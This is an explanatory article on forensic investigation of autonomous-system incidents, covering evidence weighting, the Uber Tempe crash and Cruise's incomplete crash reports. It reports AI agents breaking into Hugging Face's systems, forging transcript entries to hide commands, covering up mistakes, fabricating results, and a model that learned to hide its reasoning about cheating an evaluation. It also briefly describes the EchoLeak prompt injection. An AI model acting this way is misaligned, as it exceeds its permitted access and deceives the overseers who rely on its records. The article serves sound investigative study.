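# Investigating incidents with autonomous systems: logs, transcripts and the system's own account

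## What investigators have to work with, and how to weigh it

Investigating incidents with autonomous systems is a young branch of accident investigation and digital forensics. It deals with machines that choose their own actions for minutes or hours at a time, such as self-driving cars and AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. When one of these machines kills a pedestrian, wipes a database or breaks into another company's servers, someone has to work out what it did, what led to it and who is responsible.

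Investigators start after the event, when the car is wrecked or the agent's run has ended. The company may also have withdrawn the model behind the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is by three outside researchers who spent six days on the case at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. They had about 1,300 records of agents' runs and a dump of the messages that the agents had sent one another.

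Access to the model is of limited help in establishing what happened during an incident. A new run of the same model has no memory of the earlier one, so its answers about the incident are guesses based on whatever the questioner shows it. Investigators also can't count on reproducing the event. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) ran a personal assistant named OpenClaw on a test machine and compared the disk before and after each action. Although they fixed every variable under their control, the agent behaved differently from run to run. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic chores. The model may also have changed since the incident. A provider can update or retire a model without telling anyone, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-,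 Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, and an outside investigator usually can't prove which version produced a given output. New runs do show what a model tends to do, and METR asks for that kind of access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But investigators depend on records and statements to establish what the model did on a particular day.

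### The records, and who can change them

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it instructions, the model writes some text and sends a command to an outside program, the result comes back, and the loop starts again. A tool call is one such command and its result. The model's chain of thought is the text it writes as it reasons, before or between its actions. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. An activity log is a machine-made record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, usually with times. Cars keep activity logs too. Usage varies. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies "log" to any record generated by the use of an AI system, including error codes and an agent's test scores.

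| Record | Who writes it | Who usually holds it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Software, automatically | The system's operator or maker | Whoever administers the machine; an agent with write access to the file |
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent | The company that runs the agent, or the user on whose computer it runs | The same parties; an agent that interferes with its own tool calls |
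| Chain of thought | The model | The model's provider, which may pass on only a summary | The provider, by shortening or withholding it |
| Another party's log | The software of a tool provider, a cloud host or the victim | That party | That party; the agent only if it breaks in |
| Incident report | Staff of the company involved, or an outside investigator | The author and the recipient | The author, and anyone with a right to redact |
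| Self-report | The system or person whose conduct is in question | Whoever asked for it | The author, who can also give a new version |

No single party holds all of this evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the deployer, which runs an agent and offers it to users, from the providers of the tools that the agent calls. The deployer can in principle see every input and output, though it may choose not to store them to protect its users' privacy. A tool provider sees only how the agent uses its tool. If an agent buys a plane ticket, the booking site's log records the purchase but not the instruction that led to it. The log is still more valuable as evidence than its limited contents suggest, because the deployer did not write it and cannot edit it.

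Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's findings depend on their access to evidence. An AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer, who has the weights and the training data, traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has the prompts, the tool calls and the record of its policy checks. It can show, with medium confidence, that a suspect document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can establish that the harmful advice was systematic but not where it came from, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. The confidence grades are also invented, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that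 nobody has yet evaluated their scheme across a body of real investigations. Still, it is hard to dispute that the party first harmed by an incident often cannot get the evidence that best explains it.

Investigators are most tempted to rely on the chain of thought, because traditional software leaves no comparable record. On OpenClaw the transcript contains it, but only as the model's provider returns it. Gruber and Hilgert found that for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, this means a summary and an encrypted block instead of the full reasoning, though they thought the summaries from one Gemini model were informative. Even the full text may misstate why the model acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that stated reasoning does not always match the process behind an action, and cites experiments in which developers penalised a model for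 reasoning about cheating and thereby taught it to hide the behaviour.

Incident reports are indirect evidence of what a system did, because a person has chosen what goes into them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the inputs and reasoning that would show why the model followed those instructions. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether it misread the hidden text as a user's request or identified it as hostile and followed it anyway. Current proposals and, increasingly, laws set out what a report should contain.

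### Statements before, during and after the act

The weight of a statement about an act depends on when it was made. If an instruction, a plan in a chain of thought or a company's assurance to a regulator came before the act, its author could not have tailored it to the outcome. But people and agents sometimes drop plans, so a plan followed by the matching tool call is much stronger evidence than either alone. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained the idea of cheating an evaluation by skipping its tests.

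Statements made during the act include the reasoning between tool calls and the messages agents send one another. They are written close to the events, but the agent writing them may have misread what was happening. Many are also written for a particular reader. A message urging another agent to help, for example, is meant to get that help, so an investigator should not read it as a neutral description of the situation.

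A self-report is what a system or person says about its own conduct after the fact. It is easier to shape than a record made at the time, because the outcome is known and the author may have a good idea of what the investigator hopes or fears to hear. This applies to a driver in an interview and to an agent in a chat window. The agent has a further handicap, because in a long run the software may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Gruber and Hilgert advise investigators to look for the transcript entries that mark where this happened. An agent questioned after such a point may be working from the summary, but it will give a fluent account either way. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how far such accounts should be believed.

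### Five questions for any record

An investigator can ask five questions about any record. Is it complete? Is it intact? Whose action does it show? What interest did its author have? Is it independent of the other evidence?

Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the records contain, and it falls quickly as logs are deleted. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. Anthropic, as Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies; Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The exact text that the software assembled for the model at the moment of decision is usually lost after the request unless somebody has arranged to log it. The EU's AI Act, which applies in stages, requires high-risk systems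 to support automatic recording of events, but those logs need not include everything the model read. OpenAI also narrowed the record available to the METR investigation by limiting it to the period from June 26 to July 13, 2026, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An investigator who finds no trace of an act therefore has to ask whether the records would have shown it.

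A record has integrity if it was true when the system wrote it and nobody has changed it since. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anybody alters the file, detects later changes but not entries that were false from the start. In the Hugging Face case, some agents found a way to display one command in the transcript while running another, and no hash would have caught the forged entry. Comparing the transcript with a second record sometimes catches this kind of forgery. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and writes it to both the runtime log and the transcript, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has tampered with the transcript. An investigator has a day to make this comparison before the log disappears.

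Attribution means establishing which system, run or person carried out an action. Forensic scientists separate three levels of claim, which *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) lists as source, activity and offence. Suppose a log shows that an account's access key was used to delete a backup. The source-level claim is only that the command came from that key. The claim that a particular agent used the key is at the activity level, and it is less certain because a colleague or another agent might have held the same key. Whether the deletion was an offence is for a court to decide. Investigators can easily go from identifying the key to naming a culprit without noticing. In OpenClaw, when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from the "user", so a reader with only that file would blame a human for instructions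 that an agent wrote. Gruber and Hilgert propose to class each action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. Investigators will probably use the indeterminate class less often than they should.

Whoever writes an account has an interest in what it says, though not necessarily a guilty one. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour in which its models had, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data or transferred files onto the open internet. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier documented 44 incidents across several companies, some of which involved fabricated results or attempts to cover tracks. Given these incidents, investigators should not accept an agent's report of success merely because the agent seems to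 have no motive to lie. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, and companies seldom invent embarrassments. But the disclosure may be incomplete, since developers, as Ezell and colleagues observe, have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

Outside investigators can have interests that affect their work too. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which the team valued at roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the text. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing such interests helps readers judge in which direction an error would probably lean, although an interest does not by itself make a finding wrong.

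Independence is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a large number of documents looks like strong evidence. Suppose a company issues a statement about an incident, three newspapers report the statement, and an incident database adds an entry based on the news coverage. The investigator has five documents, but all of them rest on the company's account. Two of the main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, do take their cases from news articles.

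### The likelihood ratio

How far a piece of evidence should move an opinion is something one can put in numbers. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. With E for the evidence and H for the claim,

likelihood ratio = P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

where P(E|H) stands for the probability of E if H is true. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) introduces the idea with two urns. Urn 1 holds 99 red balls and one green, urn 2 holds 99 green and one red. Somebody chooses an urn out of sight and draws a red ball. The chance of red is 0.99 from urn 1 and 0.01 from urn 2, so the draw favours urn 1 by a ratio of 99.

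That does not make urn 1 99% certain. In the standard rule, which *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out for courts, the ratio multiplies the odds that held before the evidence came in:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the urn came from a store of a hundred in which only one was of the first type, the odds that it was that type were 1 to 99 before the draw, and a red ball makes them even at best. The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore these prior odds. Experts disagree about how to estimate the ratio in real cases even in established forensic fields, and investigators of AI agents have much less experience to draw on. The following example therefore uses invented figures to show which assumption most affects the conclusion.

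A company finds that a backup has disappeared. One agent had access to it and, when asked, denies deleting it. Suppose the odds that the agent is innocent, meaning only that it did not delete the backup, start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that innocent agents deny the deletion with probability 0.95 (a few confess to things they have not done) and guilty ones with probability 0.6. The denial is weak evidence because guilty agents often deny too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises the probability of innocence from 50% to about 61%.

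The investigator then opens the agent's activity log and finds no entry for a deletion. The probability of finding no entry is 0.99 if the agent is innocent and 0.02 if it is guilty, assuming logging fails one time in fifty. The ratio is 0.99/0.02, or about 50. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 78 to 1 that the agent is innocent, or a probability of about 99%.

The figure of 0.02 depends on the assumption that the agent could not alter the log. If a guilty agent had a 30% chance of erasing the entry, there would be two possible explanations for a clean log from a guilty agent. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) handles such cases by weighting the likelihood under each explanation by that explanation's probability and adding the results. Here, a clean log is certain if the agent erased the entry and has a probability of 0.02 if it did not.

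P(clean log | guilty) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314

The ratio for the log falls from about 50 to 0.99/0.314, or about 3.2. Together with the denial, it gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of innocence. The chance that the agent did it has risen from roughly one in 80 to one in six, although the contents of the log have not changed.

Even 83% is too high. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if guilty agents that deny are no more likely to leave a clean log than guilty agents that don't. That is a poor assumption when one agent produced both pieces of evidence, because an agent that has erased a log entry is unlikely to confess. Suppose that every agent that erases the entry also denies the deletion, and that the overall denial rate among guilty agents is still 0.6. Half of those denials then come from agents that erased the entry.

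P(denial and clean log | guilty) = 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.306

For an innocent agent, the probability of both a clean log and a denial is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The ratio is then about 3.1, which puts the probability of innocence at about 75%. The clean log alone would have given 76%, so the denial adds no evidence of innocence. An investigator who treated it as independent evidence would be counting the same agent twice.

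A log that the agent could not reach would be stronger evidence. Suppose the company that stores the backups keeps its own record of deletions, with the same probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, and the record shows no deletion by this agent. The full ratio of about 50 then applies, and the odds of innocence rise to about 150 to 1, provided that the agent had not used somebody else's key.

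## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a driver's statement against the logs

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene, the first pedestrian killed in a crash involving a self-driving car. Uber's experimental driving system had been controlling the car for 19 minutes. The only person inside, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. She told federal investigators that she had been watching the system's display. The investigators also had several records from Uber, which had a large interest in the outcome, and one record that nobody involved in the crash could alter.

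### How the NTSB works

Tempe police investigated the crash as a possible crime, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated its causes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. The agency determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. These limits presumably make companies more willing to explain what went wrong.

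The NTSB, which some people now want to replicate for AI incidents, also brings companies into its investigations as "parties" that supply data and people who know the equipment. In Tempe the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report that supported the final one, the group that examined the driving system consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's division and a technical adviser from Volvo. The same Uber manager was in the NTSB group that reviewed Uber's training and safety culture.

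### The last six seconds in the car's log

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually assigned it a goal typical of its class. For example, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions). If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan.

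Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
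|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; history lost |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; history lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
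| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it wrongly predicted that Herzberg was travelling along the left lane with the traffic, when she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

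Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g. Because this emergency called for more, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact.

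Each log entry records a calculation. "Vehicle" at 5.6 seconds means that the software classified the radar data that way. "Static" often means only that the software had just discarded the history it needed to calculate a speed, since Herzberg was walking the whole time. The software classified her as a car, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, so the labels are a poor description of what was on Mill Avenue. The log is still very good evidence of why the car did not brake, because the car acted on these calculations. The sensors' distance measurements are more reliable than the labels, and the NTSB used them to place Herzberg about 350 feet ahead of the car at the first detection.

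The speeds can mislead too. The car began to slow for a right turn on its planned route before the software registered an emergency, and this slowing can be mistaken for a reaction to Herzberg. Because of a communication delay, it is also unclear from the log whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact began before Vasquez took the wheel.

Investigators also needed time to interpret the logs correctly. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. Those figures barely changed in the final report, but the explanation of the system's design changed more. The preliminary report, citing Uber, stated that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report instead describes the one-second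 delay, the conditions for braking afterwards and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators may need the software's developers to explain a log even when it times events to a tenth of a second.

### Testing what Vasquez said

Phoenix New Times reported that Vasquez told police her personal and work phones were in the car but she had not been using them. She told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had used neither until she called 911. She said that moments before the crash she had been attending to and interacting with the display, a tablet in the middle of the dashboard on which operators noted unusual events.

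The tablet's own log contains no touch by Vasquez and no message that needed her response during the last 19 minutes. This is strong evidence that she wasn't "interacting" with the tablet, but she could still have been watching it, because a tablet doesn't record who looks at it.

About 15 minutes before the drive began, the cabin camera recorded Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. NTSB analysts found that she looked down towards that spot for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

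Police analysed the same video and counted 204 downward looks over 11.8 miles, according to KYMA, an Arizona broadcaster. Courthouse News reports that police found she looked down for almost 7 of the nearly 22 minutes the car was in motion, or roughly 32%. The two analyses covered different stretches of driving, but the shares are close. They differ on when she looked up, which police put at half a second before impact. Timing a glance from video takes some judgement, and the car covered about 30 feet in the disputed half second, but by either estimate she looked up too late to stop.

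The video could not show what was on the phone, so police served search warrants on Hulu, Netflix and Google. Hulu's records showed that Vasquez's account had streamed the television talent show *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. Hulu had no stake in who was to blame, and neither Vasquez nor Uber could edit its records. Uber had supplied both the tablet's log and the cabin video, and stood to gain if investigators blamed Vasquez.

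Hulu's records alone don't prove that Vasquez was watching a show. They show that her account was streaming, but somebody else could have been using it on another device, or she could have been listening to the singing contest without watching it. The records are also timed only to the minute, so they can't establish what she was doing in the last six seconds. The cabin video resolves most of these doubts. It places a phone where she kept looking, and police noted that she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh while looking down. No record shows the phone's screen. Still, for her statement to be true, somebody else would have had to be streaming on her Hulu account throughout the trip while she repeatedly looked below the display for some other reason. The NTSB's conclusion that the phone distracted her is much more likely.

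Vasquez also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The car's forward video seems to support her, since Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact. Braking tests at the site implied that a driver had to be braking fully by about that moment to stop in time. Judging by the video alone, even an attentive driver would probably have hit Herzberg.

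The camera recorded a darker road than a person would have seen. Four nights after the crash, police stationed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the edge of the road and drove the same Volvo towards her under the same lighting. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, but he or she was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that is a generous estimate of how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. The NTSB relied on a more cautious argument, which started from the point where the car came out of a curve, 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then in plain view of anyone watching the road, and an attentive driver would have had about 1.9 seconds to notice her and brake. The agency concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

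### The criminal case and the probable cause

Claims Journal (2018) reported that police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and said Vasquez could face a charge of vehicular manslaughter. In September 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, explains that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour after she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her statement against the records. According to Streetsblog's *Report Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019), Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

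The NTSB also gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. But it then examined why her inattention had been enough to kill someone, and the evidence implicated Uber. The company had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In the ten months or so before the crash, Uber had used its in-car cameras to catch 18 operators breaking the phone rule, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

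The commentator behind the website Visual Expert objects that the list of contributing factors leaves out the driving software. The omission is odd, given how much of the report deals with the software's failures. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will fail and that its developer must plan for this, so it faulted Uber for managing the software's limits badly. Readers who see only the one-paragraph probable cause will get a lopsided picture of the findings.

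### Could Uber have shaped the evidence?

One objection to the NTSB's investigation is that it depended on Uber, which had a great deal to lose. The investigators built the timeline themselves, but they used a data summary and a playback that Uber provided, and they needed Uber to tell them what its proprietary software was designed to do. A company in that position could leave out an awkward entry or offer a flattering explanation, and an outsider might not notice.

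The NTSB had no alternative to relying on Uber, since few people outside the company could have decoded the data, but it did have some means of checking. Volvo's own control modules had recorded the seconds around the impact, and investigators confirmed that their data on the car's motion matched Uber's. The log was also damaging to Uber, which makes it unlikely that the company had doctored it. Volvo's involvement helped too, because its interests differed from Uber's. Its simulations found that its braking system, which was disabled at the time of the crash, would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed sharply.

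These checks did not cover how Uber's software classified Herzberg. Volvo's modules recorded the car's motion but not the software's output, and the module that logs activations of Volvo's collision-avoidance systems had no data because those systems were off. The sequence of classifications (vehicle, other and bicycle) therefore rests on Uber's data alone. Uber's data is also the only basis for its claim, drawn from its own simulation, that its September 2018 software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The NTSB attributes the claim to Uber but cites the simulation in its analysis as support for the changes Uber had made.

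Relying on Uber's log probably did little harm in this case. The finding against Vasquez rests heavily on Hulu's records, which did not come from Uber, and the findings that rest on Uber's log are mostly unfavourable to Uber. Investigators would be in a much weaker position if a company's log cleared the company and no second record existed. US regulators have since required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but the NTSB (2026), in its report on crashes of two partly automated Fords, still lists the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue.

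## The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2023: a report that left out the dragging

When one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, already had a federal duty to report crashes. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

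Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first two reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The fullest account of how that happened is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But unlike the NTSB in Tempe, they were working for the company under investigation and its parent. They also interviewed no regulators. An appendix by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyses the crash itself.

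### Why the car drove on

Exponent found that the Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. As she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, the software kept losing track of her. The Cruise car began to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before impact, which cut its speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on the location of the impact, which it calculated from its tracking of nearby objects in the last moments before contact. By then the woman was lying face down on the road, and the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

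The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was designed to stop the car in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a valid place to stop. The car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph, and the software never recognised that someone was underneath. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, the design allowed a car to continue for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

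As in Tempe, the software's label was wrong, but it explains what the car did next. Other data from the same car contradicted the label. The left-side camera showed the woman's lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the anti-lock brakes and traction control both registered disturbances. Exponent could correct the label only because Cruise had kept these recordings. Exponent relied on Cruise for the data and could not guarantee that they were complete, but its main finding was unfavourable to Cruise. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA in its recall report that a car might pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

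Exponent calculated that the car's collision with her "may not have been avoidable", but listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Cruise was less cautious in its blog post releasing the reports, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise had evidence of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. His photographs were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on, but its access records do not show which files they looked at, so Quinn Emanuel could not establish who had seen the photographs of the trail.

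The car had also recorded a 45-second video from nine cameras, which Cruise staff came to call the full video. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 a.m. In the meantime Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from data the car had sent to the company's remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he wrote in the crisis chat channel, which had 77 members at the time, that the car had driven on another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

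The leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had responded by showing journalists a 21-second clip that ended at about the moment its car reached the woman. The leaders decided to keep using the clip and to leave the company's public statement as it was. Press officers kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The car did stop, but only very briefly before it drove off with her underneath.

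According to notes from an earlier internal review, one remote assistance operator described how "you could see and hear the bumps". The law firm Quinn Emanuel learned of this operator and a colleague only after Cruise had laid off 24% of its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

### What each agency saw and heard

On October 3 Cruise briefed a series of public bodies. It planned for Wood to play the full video and for the team to answer any questions. Wood was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing.

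| Audience and time | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Full video, twice, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video, two or three attempts, none clear and complete; Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Participants disagree | Nothing explicit; some recall a technical term for pulling over |
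| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m., by telephone | None; the two people on the call disagree about whether Cruise offered it | Nothing |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, several times, without problems | Confirmed it when officials asked |

The team that briefed NHTSA had prepared for questions about the dragging. According to notes from its preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, considered this the "biggest issue candidly". The team chose to show the full video because it did not want NHTSA to accuse it of hiding anything. But the picture froze or went blank, and at least two participants recalled that Wood once paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody then described the missed footage to the officials.

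One exchange probably left the NHTSA officials worse informed. While discussing whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped person, Wood said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, though one participant thought an NHTSA official had said it first. Wood was probably talking about the rescue, but a listener could easily have concluded that the car had stayed where it was. After the meeting, Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file.

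It is still uncertain which video the DMV saw. The department maintains that the footage ended with the car's first stop. Several Cruise participants recalled the full video, but one shared the DMV's recollection. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic examination of Wood's computer established that he had the full video and shorter versions, and that he had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but it did not show which version he had played.

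On October 13 Cruise showed the DMV different footage, and an official objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That remark doesn't establish whether the DMV had seen the full video, because Luu, a technology writer who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, lists the 12-second clip as a nine-camera video too. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full video and that connection problems had probably hidden the end of it. That is plausible, since Wood apologised to a colleague about his bandwidth as soon as the earlier meeting ended, but the law firm had heard only Cruise's side.

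It is harder to establish what was said on the telephone call to the Public Utilities Commission. Cruise's employee said he had offered to show the video and the commission's analyst had declined. She swore in a declaration that he had made no such offer. Quinn Emanuel found support for his account in an internal comment of October 10, written before the dispute began. But the colleague who wrote it asked him two weeks later whether Cruise had shared the video, so she was presumably repeating what he had told her.

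### The written reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The agency issued it in June 2021 because its sources of timely crash notifications had been limited and inconsistent, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Under the version in force in October 2023, a company had to report a crash within a day if it caused injury or property damage and the driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of it. The report had to include a written description of events before, during and after the crash, and the company had to update it after 10 and 30 days.

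Cruise left these reports largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3 he sent a draft to Fenrick, Rubenstein and the communications director for approval. The revisions changed "launching the pedestrian in front of the AV" to "deflecting" and removed a line about the lack of damage to the car. Nobody raised the dragging, although Fenrick had identified it as the biggest issue that morning. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

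Before the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and, in particular, any news of the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. Four days earlier, Forbes had published a local politician's account of the dragging. Cruise did not require a lawyer to check a report that the paralegal had judged to need no changes.

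The 30-day report, filed in early November, did mention the movement. General Motors had urged Cruise to include it, and Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, overruled Rubenstein, who thought it unnecessary. The added sentence describes the car "pulling the individual forward", which understates dragging someone under a car.

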